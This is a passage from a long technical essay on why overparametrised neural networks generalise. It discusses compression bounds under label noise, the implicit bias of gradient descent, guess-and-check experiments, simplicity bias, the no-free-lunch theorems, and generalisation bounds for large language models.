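Suppose that 10% of the labels in a ten-class problem are wrong, and that each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other nine classes. Recording which labels are wrong takes about 0.47 bits per example, and recording what they were changed to takes another 0.32. A model that fits every label has to contain this information, so it needs about 0.79 bits per example on top of whatever it needs for the true pattern. The length therefore grows in proportion to n, and in the bound the two cancel:

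√( 0.79 × 0.69 / 2 ) ≈ 0.52

More data doesn't reduce this. Neither does a better prior, because no code fixed in advance can describe random errors in fewer bits on average. Averaging over many models doesn't help if all of them fit every label. The table compares an exact fit with a model that learns the true pattern in 8,000 bits and doesn't fit the wrong labels.

| | Training error | Bound, 50,000 examples | Bound, 5 million examples |
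|---|---|---|---|
| Fits every label | 0 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Ignores the wrong labels | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.12 |

The lowest possible error on new data with the same noise is 0.10. The bound for the second model approaches it, while the bound for the exact fit never comes close. The tighter formula for models with no training error lowers the exact fit's bound only from 0.52 to 0.42. So these bounds are not vacuous for an exact fit to noisy labels, but they can't show that it is benign. Dziugaite and Roy seem to have anticipated this difficulty, since they suspected their approach might need the lowest achievable error to be close to zero. The uniform convergence bounds of Koehler and colleagues reach the optimum with noise, but only for linear regression.

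A high upper bound on error does not prove that the error is high. But *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (2023) shows that fitting noisy labels does lasting harm even when the learning rule returns the shortest program consistent with every training label. The rule's overfitting is tempered, which means that as the training set grows, its error stays above the best achievable but below that of random guessing. The proof first bounds the program length needed to fit noisy data, then bounds the error of any rule that returns programs of that length.

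*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves a similar result for neural networks that classify inputs into two classes, both for the smallest network that fits every label and for one drawn at random from all those that do. The proof constructs a network in which one part copies a "teacher" network that generates the true labels, another part memorises which labels have been flipped, and two final layers combine them to reverse the answer on the memorised examples. The results require the number of examples to be large compared with the square of the input dimension, but small enough that the same input is unlikely to appear twice with conflicting labels.

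This agrees with experiments by Mallinar and colleagues, in which about 10% wrong training labels led to about 10% wrong predictions on clean data. If a ten-class network behaved the same way, its error on new data with the same noise would be about 19%. A bound of 42% is compatible with an error of 19% but doesn't predict it.

The calculation is also relevant to how new Wilson's proposal is. Sterkenburg and colleagues observe that his central theorem is essentially structural risk minimisation with Kolmogorov complexity as the penalty, and ask whether it is just another form of regularisation. Wilson answers that structural risk minimisation was normally used to trade some fit for lower capacity, whereas he recommends combining models that can fit everything, including noise, with a bias towards simplicity. But choosing the model with the lowest bound in the table means choosing the one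 that does not fit the wrong labels. The theorem supports using an enormous class with a preference for short models, and on noisy data it also supports the classical advice to stop short of a perfect fit.

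## Does a preference for simple solutions explain why networks generalise?

Compression bounds don't explain why training finds a network with a short description, or why such a network should fit real data. People on both sides of the dispute give much the same answer. Many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly and most of them would predict badly, but something steers training towards the ones that predict well. Wilson, who thinks no rethinking is needed, calls this a soft preference for simple solutions. Belkin, whom Sterkenburg and colleagues quote, recommends choosing the smoothest function that fits the data, and calls this "a very pure form of Occam's razor". It is less clear where the preference comes from, and whether calling it simplicity explains anything.

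### Gradient descent on linear models

In linear regression we can work out the optimiser's preference exactly. Gradient descent is used to reduce the sum of the squared errors (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². Each step changes the weights w by a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by a number that depends on the current error on that input. If the weights start at zero, they therefore remain a weighted sum of the training inputs.

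Suppose training reaches an exact fit, ŵ. Any other exact fit can be written as ŵ + v, where adding v leaves every training prediction unchanged. That means v is perpendicular to every training input, and so to ŵ, which is a sum of them. By Pythagoras,

|ŵ + v|² = |ŵ|² + |v|²

so every other exact fit is longer, and gradient descent has found the minimum-norm solution.

For instance, if the only training input is (1, 2) and its label is 5, training from zero moves the weights along the direction (1, 2) and stops at w = (1, 2), whose squared length is 5. The weights (3, 1) and (5, 0) also fit, but their squared lengths are 10 and 25. If training starts at (3, 0) instead, it ends at (3.4, 0.8), the exact fit closest to the starting point. The preference for small weights therefore depends on starting at zero as well as on the optimiser.

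This argument does not depend on the randomness of SGD. SGD computes each step from only a few examples, but the step is still a weighted sum of training inputs, so if SGD reaches an exact fit, it is the same one that full-batch gradient descent reaches.

Classification works differently because the usual loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)) for an example with margin m, never reaches zero. Once a linear classifier gets every example right, doubling its weights doubles the margins and lowers the loss, so the weights keep growing and only their direction converges. Daniel Soudry and others showed in 2018 that it converges to the direction of the classifier with the largest margin (summarised in Peleg and Hein, 2024, *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*). This happens because the steps late in training depend almost entirely on the examples closest to the boundary. An example with a margin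 of 10 has about 22,000 times the loss of one with a margin of 20.

A support vector machine is designed to compute the same largest-margin classifier, and margin bounds from the 1990s apply to it. In these linear cases, then, the optimiser's implicit bias leads to a solution that older theory already covers. Networks with many nonlinear layers are much harder to analyse. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports dramatic progress but calls the understanding of implicit bias "still far from satisfactory".

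### Is the randomness of SGD necessary?

Many practitioners have attributed good generalisation to the noise that small batches add to SGD. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every step. At first the network did far worse than with SGD, and they then changed the training procedure piece by piece.

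| Training | Steps | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, otherwise the same settings | 300 | 75.42 |
| Trained ten times as long, with a gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| Also with a limit on the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| Also with a gradient penalty and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54 |
| The same, with the penalty computed on smaller blocks of images | 3,000 | 95.68 |

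The gradient penalty comes from earlier theoretical work. When SGD takes steps of size τ, it behaves approximately as if it were minimising

L̂(w) + (τ/4) · (average over batches of |gradient on the batch|²)

The extra term favours weights at which the loss is nearly flat for every batch, not just for the whole data set. Geiping and colleagues added this term explicitly, using fixed blocks of images. When they added it to ordinary SGD as well, accuracy hardly changed (95.81%), as we would expect if SGD already has the same effect.

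These runs still used random cropping and flipping of the images. To remove that randomness too, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of each image before training and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same enlarged data set. Without altered copies, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its default settings and 90.07% after tuning.

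So noise is not necessary for good generalisation on CIFAR-10. Most of the original 20-point deficit came from a failure to train properly, since training for longer and limiting the gradients recovered about 18 points before the penalty was added. We can conclude less from the experiment about gradient descent as a whole, because every run used it and recovering the last two points required adding a penalty that favoured flat solutions.

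### Guessing the weights

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2022) went further and trained networks without gradients. Its guess-and-check method draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, and repeats until the network classifies the whole training set correctly. The number of guesses grows very quickly with the size of the training set, so the experiments used between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The network, a LeNet with more than 10,000 weights, was flexible enough to classify the training images perfectly while getting 10,000 test images wrong.

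Guess-and-check networks nevertheless reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. Chiang and colleagues proposed the *volume hypothesis* to explain this. The hypothesis is that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more volume than those that don't, so almost any method that finds a fit will probably find one that generalises well.

They grouped networks by training loss, after rescaling the weights so that the losses were comparable, and compared guessing with SGD only within each group. According to the slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, SGD would do much better without the grouping, because guessing mostly finds solutions with higher losses. If SGD's advantage comes from reaching lower losses, the grouping removes that advantage from the comparison.

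Peleg and Hein found a second problem. Chiang and colleagues started SGD from weights drawn between −1 and 1, which are unusually large for this network. Such weights produce large outputs, so the loss is tiny once the network classifies the training images correctly, and SGD almost stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. From the large starting weights, SGD had an average test accuracy of 83.6%, against 82.8% for guessing weights. From the standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guessing did no better with smaller weights, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network does not change its predictions.

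They also varied the size of the networks. Widening them improved the results of SGD and enlarged its margins but barely changed the results of guessing, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Adding layers worsened the results of guessing and either worsened those of SGD or made no difference to them, which they attribute to the architecture. When they started SGD from networks found by guessing, which already fitted the data, further training improved the test accuracy of nearly all of them.

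Still, an accuracy of 82.8% is high for randomly chosen weights. Choosing at random from all functions that fit the 16 images would give about 50%. On this task the architecture accounts for the improvement from 50% to about 83%, and SGD for the rest.

### Does the optimiser matter less with more data?

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko suspected in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) that the answer depends on the amount of data. They cite Yang and others (2026), who applied simulation methods from physics to larger training sets. In many of the models Yang and others studied, typical weights with a low training loss generalised at least as well as weights from carefully tuned SGD, although in one example the effect disappeared in wide networks.

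Pakman and colleagues studied sizes in between, with 30, 300 and 600 training images in ten classes. Guessing would take far too long, so they used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1 and estimated how many of the 2^75,958 possible weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. Their algorithm moves between settings by flipping a few weights at a time. Each time it reaches a combination of accuracies, it raises its estimate of how common that combination is and becomes less likely to return there. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates reflect the true proportions. The longest run took 645 hours.

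The table shows test accuracy in per cent for their base network. "Random" is the most common accuracy among all settings that fit the training data. We calculated the error ratios ourselves by dividing the random networks' error by that of gradient descent.

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Error ratio | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent | Error ratio |
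|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 1.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 2.0 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 1.6 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 2.2 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 1.4 |

On MNIST, gradient descent's lead shrinks from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. But the gap in percentage points must narrow when both methods approach 100% accuracy. Measured by the ratio of errors, the advantage of full-batch gradient descent grew on MNIST and shrank on Fashion-MNIST. With small batches, the base network's advantage on MNIST shrank by either measure, partly because small-batch training did worse there than full-batch training. The trend is therefore less certain than the accuracies suggest, and 600 images is far fewer than the 50,000 used in the random-label experiments.

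### A case that mathematicians can settle

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves theorems about guessing in a simpler problem, matrix factorisation. The task is to recover a table of numbers from fewer measurements than it has entries, where each measurement is a weighted sum of entries. This is possible only if the table has some structure. Here it has low rank, meaning that a few patterns of rows and columns generate the whole table. The "network" is a product of weight matrices, possibly with a nonlinear function between them.

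Guessing becomes useless as the network grows wider if the network is linear or if its nonlinear function is antisymmetric, like tanh, meaning that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. In the limit of infinite width, a network that fits the measurements is no more likely to have the rest of the table right than one drawn without looking at the data. This is because the entries of a very wide random product behave like independent random numbers, so matching some measurements gives no information about the others. By contrast, gradient descent from small starting weights provably recovers the table with a two-layer linear network, under standard conditions on the measurements. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first proof that gradient descent is sometimes necessary.

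Greater depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices produces a matrix very close to rank one, so if the true table also has rank one, the probability that guessing fails falls in proportion to 1/depth. This theorem covers only linear networks whose product has a fixed size, and it conflicts with what Peleg and Hein saw in image classifiers, where more layers made guessing worse.

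The two theorems show why, even in a toy problem, there is no single answer to whether the optimiser or the architecture explains generalisation. Both routes rely on a preference for low rank that matches the true table. Guessing with deep products succeeds because random deep products and the true table both have low rank. If the true table had high rank, the same preference would make guessing worse.

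### Networks with random weights compute simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, argue that the architecture favours functions with short descriptions. Their preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), describes the main experiment. The inputs are all 128 strings of seven binary digits, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions. A function's 128 outputs, written in order, form a string, and the function's complexity is measured by the length of that string after compression by a standard method.

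In one experiment, researchers drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. The probability of getting a particular function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity K, as 2^(−K) does. The number of functions grows with complexity at about the same exponential rate, so the two effects cancel and the network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. By contrast, a function chosen uniformly at random would almost always be complicated.

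Mingard and colleagues also varied the strength of the preference, to test whether it causes success or is only correlated with it. They used networks with tanh units, in which larger random weights weaken the preference. They trained networks with stronger and weaker preferences to fit 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. Those with the weaker preference did much worse on simple target functions, and both kinds did badly on very complicated ones. A learner with no preference, choosing uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data, did no better than chance on any target.

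The weaker preference still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as an average one, but complicated functions were so much more numerous that this was not enough. The experiment also supports Wilson's case for preferences over restrictions. When Mingard and colleagues barred the learners from every function above some level of complexity, a loose limit allowed more error, but the network with the strong preference did about as well with a loose limit as with a tight one.

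Changing the size of the random weights also changes where SGD starts, which had a large effect in Peleg and Hein's experiments. But Mingard and colleagues could predict the main trends without SGD, by combining the probability that random weights produce functions of each complexity with how well those functions fit the data. The starting point is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

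They separate the question of why a huge network generalises at all from the question of how to improve one that already generalises reasonably well. People often confuse the two, and separating them helps reconcile the experiments. The architecture's preference for simple solutions may answer most of the first question, while SGD's 13-point advantage over guessing belongs to the second. An advantage of that size still determines whether anyone would use the network.

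Wilson, too, describes the preference as one for low Kolmogorov complexity, drawing on 2024 work by Micah Goldblum and others. Damien Teney and others reach a similar view in *Neural Redshift* (2024), but stress that the preference depends on how a particular architecture translates weights into functions. They reproduced the guess-and-check results with a different loss function, but could not do so with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. They therefore think "loss landscapes" is a misleading name for the cause.

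If the architecture creates the preference for simplicity, a different architecture could create a different preference, and simplicity might not suit every task. In a 2025 paper that Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, Teney and others trace the preference to ReLU units. They find it close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to other problems, such as learning from tables of data, and conclude that it is "not universally useful".

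### Simple classes and simple models

None of these experiments explains why a simple function should predict well. Sterkenburg and colleagues think that most accounts of deep learning also leave this unexplained. Proponents of these accounts identify a preference among the functions that fit the data, interpret it as a preference for simplicity, and then assume that simplicity is good for prediction. Classical theorems don't directly support that assumption, because they concern the simplicity of a whole model class, while the new accounts appeal to the simplicity of a single model.

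The difference matters because the classical guarantee does not require any member of the class to be simple. Suppose we pick 1,000 rules before seeing any data, each so irregular that it takes a million bits to write down. With 50,000 examples, the finite-class bound on the gap between training and test error is still below 0.01, leaving out the confidence term, because there are only 1,000 rules. Classes of simple models tend to be small, since there are few short descriptions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Judea Pearl's 1978 observation that the simplicity of the members is "only incidental".

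The simplicity of a single model also depends on the language we use to describe it. Take the training example (1, 2) with label 5 again, but measure the second feature in units ten times as large, so that the input becomes (1, 0.2). Gradient descent from zero now finds the weights (4.81, 0.96). The minimum-norm solution in the old units predicts 2 for the unseen input (0, 1), while the one in the new units predicts about 0.1 for the same input, now written (0, 0.1). Each solution is the simplest exact fit in its own units, and nothing in the data favours one set of units over the other.

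Kolmogorov complexity is less sensitive, because changing the programming language changes the length of every program by at most a fixed amount. But that amount depends on the pair of languages and can be arbitrarily large, since for any network, however complicated, there is a language in which its description is one bit long.

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that classical theorists could call low capacity a kind of simplicity because a theorem already connected it with generalisation. In the new accounts, theorists call a small norm or a short description simple, then assume that it favours generalisation because it is simple. This makes a substantial assumption about the world look like a familiar principle of method.

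### Do compression bounds supply the missing theorem?

One objection is that there are theorems about single models, and Sterkenburg and colleagues consider two kinds. Norm and margin bounds only appear to be about the trained network, because their proofs use its norm to pick out a class of networks and then apply uniform convergence to that class. Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds do apply to a single model, but they are tight only if short models can fit the data. Lotfi and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing to the large amount of structure in real data sets, but Sterkenburg and colleagues think this kind of assumption itself needs explaining.

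A good reply for Wilson is that the countable-hypothesis bound holds for any prior fixed in advance, even a wrong one. A model with a short description therefore has a small generalisation gap on every problem, including one with random labels, where it would fit badly. We assume something about the data only when we expect such a model to fit *well*. Classical theory needs a similar assumption, since a class of low capacity may contain no good model.

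The dependence on language matters less here than it first seems to. Any code will do if we fix it in advance, just as any small class will do. We can even base the code on the network itself. Let P(h) be the probability that random weights produce the function h, as in the experiment with seven-digit strings. This is a legitimate prior because it does not depend on the training labels. If a network fits 600 examples exactly and computes a function h with P(h) = 2⁻⁵⁰, then its true error is at most about 5.6%, ignoring the confidence term. Pakman and colleagues describe related results for guess-and-check, by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and others, both from 2024. If a single guess produces the right function with probability p, guess-and-check needs about 1/p guesses on average, so it behaves roughly like a method that chooses from a class of 1/p functions.

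So Sterkenburg and colleagues go too far when they write that they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of single models to generalisation, at least if generalisation means a small gap, as it does in most of their paper. But they are partly right. The bound works because only a few models can have short codes, and it would work equally well for a code that gave its shortest names to the most irregular functions. The protection against overfitting comes from favouring only a few models and choosing them beforehand, which is the classical idea. This fits Wilson's claim that old theory is enough, but not the further suggestion that smooth or elegant functions predict well *because* they are simple.

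When a network fits its training data exactly, it is hard to avoid making an assumption about the problem to explain why it generalises. For a classical method restricted to a small class of functions, we can guarantee a small gap between training error and true error on every problem, because on a problem where it predicts badly, its training error will be high too. A network that fits every training label has zero training error, so the gap equals its true error. Guaranteeing a small gap on every problem would then mean guaranteeing good predictions on every problem, which is impossible for any method.

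### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

The *no-free-lunch theorems* make this precise. In the average-case version, suppose that each of the 2¹²⁸ functions on seven-digit strings is equally likely to be the target. After seeing 64 answers, every pattern of the other 64 is still equally likely, so any learner will on average get 32 of them right, whether it prefers simple functions, complicated ones or neither. In the worst-case version, every learning method has some distribution that leads it to a rule with a high error.

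It follows that every successful learning method must have an inductive bias that suits the problem. A preference for simplicity therefore can't explain success on all possible problems.

The no-free-lunch theorems do not imply that all methods do equally well on real problems. Treating all functions as equally likely means assuming that the labels we have seen give no information about the others, as in the random-label experiments. Nobody who collects data to learn from believes this about their task.

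The theorems also leave room for a general justification of some learning methods. Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald argued in 2021 that some methods take their inductive bias as an input. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, has a guarantee that holds for any class of finite capacity the user supplies, even though each class suits only some problems. An ordinary network has much of its inductive bias built into its architecture and optimiser. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore think that an explanation of its success must defend that particular bias as well as the general method.

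### Why would simple functions fit real data?

The boldest defence is that the world itself is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes that we should regard simpler propositions as more likely to be laws of nature. Chen treats this as a basic principle of inductive reasoning, which we cannot justify by anything deeper. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such a general claim is hard to believe. They add that the success of machine learning might be evidence that the world is simple, but that we then need an independent reason to believe this before we can use it to explain the success. The results on tabular data raise a further difficulty, since a preference that suited the world in general should not fail on ordinary tables.

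A more modest proposal is that our *data sets* are simple because of how people make them. Someone decides what to photograph, which categories to use and which examples to leave out. Standardised collection may leave simple patterns in the data, even if people don't put them there by hand and an image classifier has to find them from the colours of the pixels alone. An advantage of this proposal is that researchers could test it by comparing carefully curated data with data gathered less selectively. It seems less promising for text from the internet, which, as Sterkenburg and colleagues note, people hardly construct as data at all.

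The third option is to give up on a single answer and look for assumptions that hold in one domain. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that Robert Batterman and James Woodward (2025) do this for images. Batterman and Woodward think the puzzle arises because classical theory assumes almost nothing about the data. Photographs of real scenes follow very particular distributions. The brightness of one pixel is related to that of others in ways that pairwise correlations do not capture, and some image statistics follow power laws, changing in a regular way with scale. On their account, networks succeed on images because they are good at finding and using this structure, which the data sets contain because it exists in the world.

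Of the three options, this one fits the evidence best. It allows a preference to work for images and fail for tables, and it agrees with Lotfi and colleagues' finding that a convolutional network had a better bound than an MLP on normal images but a worse one on images with shuffled pixels. Wilson's paper contains similar evidence about symmetry. In predicting properties of molecules, which do not change when a molecule is rotated, a network with a soft preference for rotational symmetry did as well as one with the symmetry built in. Where the data had only an approximate symmetry or none, the soft preference did much better than the built-in symmetry, so softness limited the harm from a preference that did not match the data.

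Image statistics cannot fully explain generalisation, even for images. The random-label experiments kept the same photographs and changed only the labels, yet the networks' predictions on new images became no better than guessing. The structure that explains generalisation must include how images relate to their labels. For example, most small changes to a picture of a horse leave it a picture of a horse.

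Sterkenburg and colleagues call the local approach something of a retreat, because it replaces a general principle with separate investigations of which preferences suit which domains. They also doubt that Batterman and Woodward would call the structure they identify simplicity. But if a preference must suit its problem, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply, the explanation has to include facts about particular kinds of data. Batterman and Woodward leave open whether the same power laws appear in data other than images.

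## Does the dispute apply to language and diffusion models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers with more weights than training examples, trained repeatedly on the same images until they fitted every label. An explanation that relies on the statistics of photographs may not apply to text, and developers also train large language models under quite different conditions.

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that came next. The loss is measured in nats, or in bits if the logarithm has base 2. Most sentences can continue in several ways, so even a perfect model has a positive loss on new text. To fit its training text exactly, a model would have to give every next token a probability of 1.

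### More tokens than parameters

DeepMind's Gopher had about as many parameters as training tokens. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and others at DeepMind concluded that many such models had been trained on far too little text. They trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on nearly five times as much text with the same amount of computation, and it outperformed Gopher, as *EfficientLLM* (2025) recounts. They recommended increasing parameters and tokens together.

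Many developers now train smaller models on well over Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, because smaller models are cheaper to run. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes two models whose developers released the training data.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Examples or tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 50,000 images | 0.03 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion tokens | 1.1 |
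| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | 20 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion tokens | 170 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 5.93 trillion tokens | 850 |

At 32 bits per weight, the smaller Olmo model has about 0.04 bits of storage for each training token. To predict every token with certainty, a model would have to store all the unpredictable information in the text. Typical language models have a loss of almost 3 bits per token. Unless nearly all of that loss is avoidable, the smaller Olmo model could not fit its training text exactly, however long it trained, so it is not overparametrised by the definition used for the image classifiers.

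### Why a single pass leaves a small gap

The smaller Olmo model made one pass through its 5.93 trillion tokens, and the larger one stopped slightly short of a full pass. In a single pass, the model's weights do not yet depend on a batch when the model reaches it. The loss on each batch is therefore an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text, and the training curve is in effect a curve of test loss.

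A gap can still appear if the trained model does better on passages it trained on than on new ones, but it has had only one chance to memorise each passage. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, divide test loss into the randomness of the text itself, the model's failure to fit its training text more closely, and the generalisation gap. They report that the gap tends to be extremely small compared with the other two when the model makes only a few passes through the data. The puzzle of why a model that fits its training data perfectly can still predict well hardly arises here, because these models are nowhere near fitting their training text perfectly.

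This depends on the text being fresh. Much of the text on the web is duplicated, and removing duplicates cut the Olmo developers' collection from 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion. They then deliberately repeated some material, so their "single pass" includes a collection of code about three times and a collection of mathematical web pages about 4.5 times. They avoided heavier repetition because earlier work had found that its benefits diminish quickly.

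### When the old conditions return

If fresh text runs short, developers may have to repeat their training data much more. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) studies this with models of up to 600 million parameters and as little as 30 million tokens of fresh text, extended by repetition or paraphrase. The researchers chose the weight decay strength by measuring loss on held-out documents, as a classical statistician would.

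Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to particular uses, already recreates the conditions of the image experiments. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on long worked solutions to problems. They trained one version once on each of 51,200 solutions and another 128 times on each of 400 of them, so both versions received the same number of updates. The 400 solutions contain at most 4 million tokens, fewer than one for every 1,700 parameters. The table shows average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions, and the share of training tokens that the 7-billion-parameter model predicted correctly.

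| Passes | Solutions | Training tokens correct, Olmo 3 7B (%) | Accuracy, Olmo 3 7B (%) | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7 | 17.2 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2 | 36.5 | 29.1 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0 | 38.8 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 12.4 |

The Olmo model did best on the benchmarks after memorising its training data, and memorising it more thoroughly did no harm. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. The loss on held-out solutions kept rising as accuracy improved, so the overfitting looks benign when measured by benchmark accuracy but was harmful in the ordinary way when measured by the loss the model was trained to reduce. Part of the improvement in accuracy came from the model learning to finish its answers. It completed only 24% of them after one pass through the data, compared with about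 89% after 32 passes. The smaller Qwen model got much worse with heavy repetition. Kopiczko and colleagues did not establish why repetition helps and present this as an open problem.

Fine-tuning uses little data compared with the main training run. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's post-training used 45 billion tokens in total, less than 1% of the main run. But this stage shapes how the model answers users, so the old questions about memorisation still matter there.

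### Bounds for dependent words and unlimited losses

The compression bounds for image classifiers assume independent examples and an error between 0 and 1. In text, tokens depend on one another, and a language model's loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gives the correct token. This loss has no upper limit because p can be close to zero. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) addressed both problems and gave the first informative bounds for these models.

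They avoided the dependence by treating a whole document as one example. To limit the loss they used *prediction smoothing*, which mixes the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the V tokens in its vocabulary:

p = (1 − α)·p_model + α/V

Smoothing keeps every token's probability at or above α/V. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a uniform guess has a loss of 15.62 bits. With α = 0.1, the worst possible loss is about 18.9 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token.

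Lotfi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 whose weights could change only within a small, partly random set of directions. The number of documents was small for a model of this size, so a useful bound required an extremely compressible network. The bound on the compressed model's loss was 12.12 bits per token, which is better than guessing. Its actual loss was 10.53 bits, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. An ordinary GPT-2 had a loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound of 70.76 bits was vacuous.

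They also reported that larger models have better bounds, and concluded that larger models are not merely better at regurgitating their training data. The evidence is too weak to support this conclusion, because the bounds for five model sizes, up to 849 million parameters, lay between 11.95 and 12.12 bits with no steady trend, and they all apply to heavily compressed models.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, much the same group (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) count tokens instead of documents. For each token, they hold the preceding context fixed and compare the loss on the token that actually followed with the average loss if the source were to draw that token again. Given everything earlier in the text, the difference is zero on average. The running sum of these differences is called a martingale, and it stays small for much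 the same reason as a sum of independent errors does, even though the tokens depend on one another. The familiar bound then holds with n equal to the number of tokens.

This allowed much milder compression. They rounded the weights of Meta's pretrained LLaMA2 models to about 2 bits each and evaluated the models on 1.2 trillion tokens. Random guessing has a loss of 14.97 bits per token.

| Model | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Bound on next-token error (%) |
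|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.50 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 47.85 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 58.26 |

These models write good text, so the bounds no longer apply to severely weakened substitutes. But the bounds get looser as the model grows, because the model's description gets longer while the amount of data stays the same.

### Why the bounds can tighten with scale

Finzi and colleagues let the data grow with the model, at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. If rounding leaves b bits for each of N parameters, and there are D tokens, the complexity is

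C ≈ 0.69·b·N/D

which stays constant as N and D grow together. They prove that the loss of the rounded and smoothed model exceeds the original model's training loss by at most

C·ln V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + (loss added by rounding)

where Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token around the value the model itself would expect. The 2024 bound multiplied the worst possible loss by √C. Here C itself multiplies the largest term, which is smaller because C is below 1. With b = 3 and a vocabulary of 50,000, they estimate the following typical values.

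| Term | Size (nats) | Shrinks as models grow? |
|---|---|---|
| C·ln V | 1.2 | No |
| √(2C), the cost of smoothing | 0.47 | No |
| Loss added by rounding | 0.1 | Yes |
| Σ·√C | 0.03 | Yes, towards a floor |

The total is about 1.8 nats. The training loss is around 2 nats and random guessing gives about 11, so the bound is informative but still allows a loss nearly twice as high as in training. Finzi and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of open models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using versions saved partway through training to get the right ratio. The bound improved with model size, but the improvement came from the smaller terms, and they had to leave out the largest model because the rounding failed.

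Their second argument suggests that C itself should fall. The training text can be sent to someone who has an identical untrained model by encoding each token with the current model and then training both copies on it. The total length of the message is the area under the training curve. Subtracting the length of the same text encoded with the finished model gives an estimate of how much information the model has absorbed. For Pythia, this information grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, while the data grew in proportion to the number of parameters, so the information per token fell. The resulting bounds are looser than the others at Pythia's scale, but Finzi and colleagues expect them to become tighter than the others at around 20 to 30 billion parameters. They acknowledge that the argument does not explain why the training curve has the shape it relies on. *Sparse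 Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) also obtains a better bound for a larger model, using a different method based on the features active inside the model.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* cites the work on language models as evidence that PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds still apply at this scale. They do, but the main bound of Finzi and colleagues depends little on a preference for simple models. It gives all networks of a given size with rounded weights the same description length, so it is essentially the classical bound for a finite hypothesis class.

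Olmo 3 was trained on so many tokens per parameter that classical counting works even without the rounding. The finite-class formula gave a vacuous bound of 19 for the small Inception network. With the martingale argument in place of independence, the same formula applies to Olmo 3's 7 billion 32-bit weights and 5.93 trillion tokens. It shows that the next-token error can exceed the training error by at most about 0.11, leaving aside the confidence term and the repeated text.

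### What a small gap leaves unexplained

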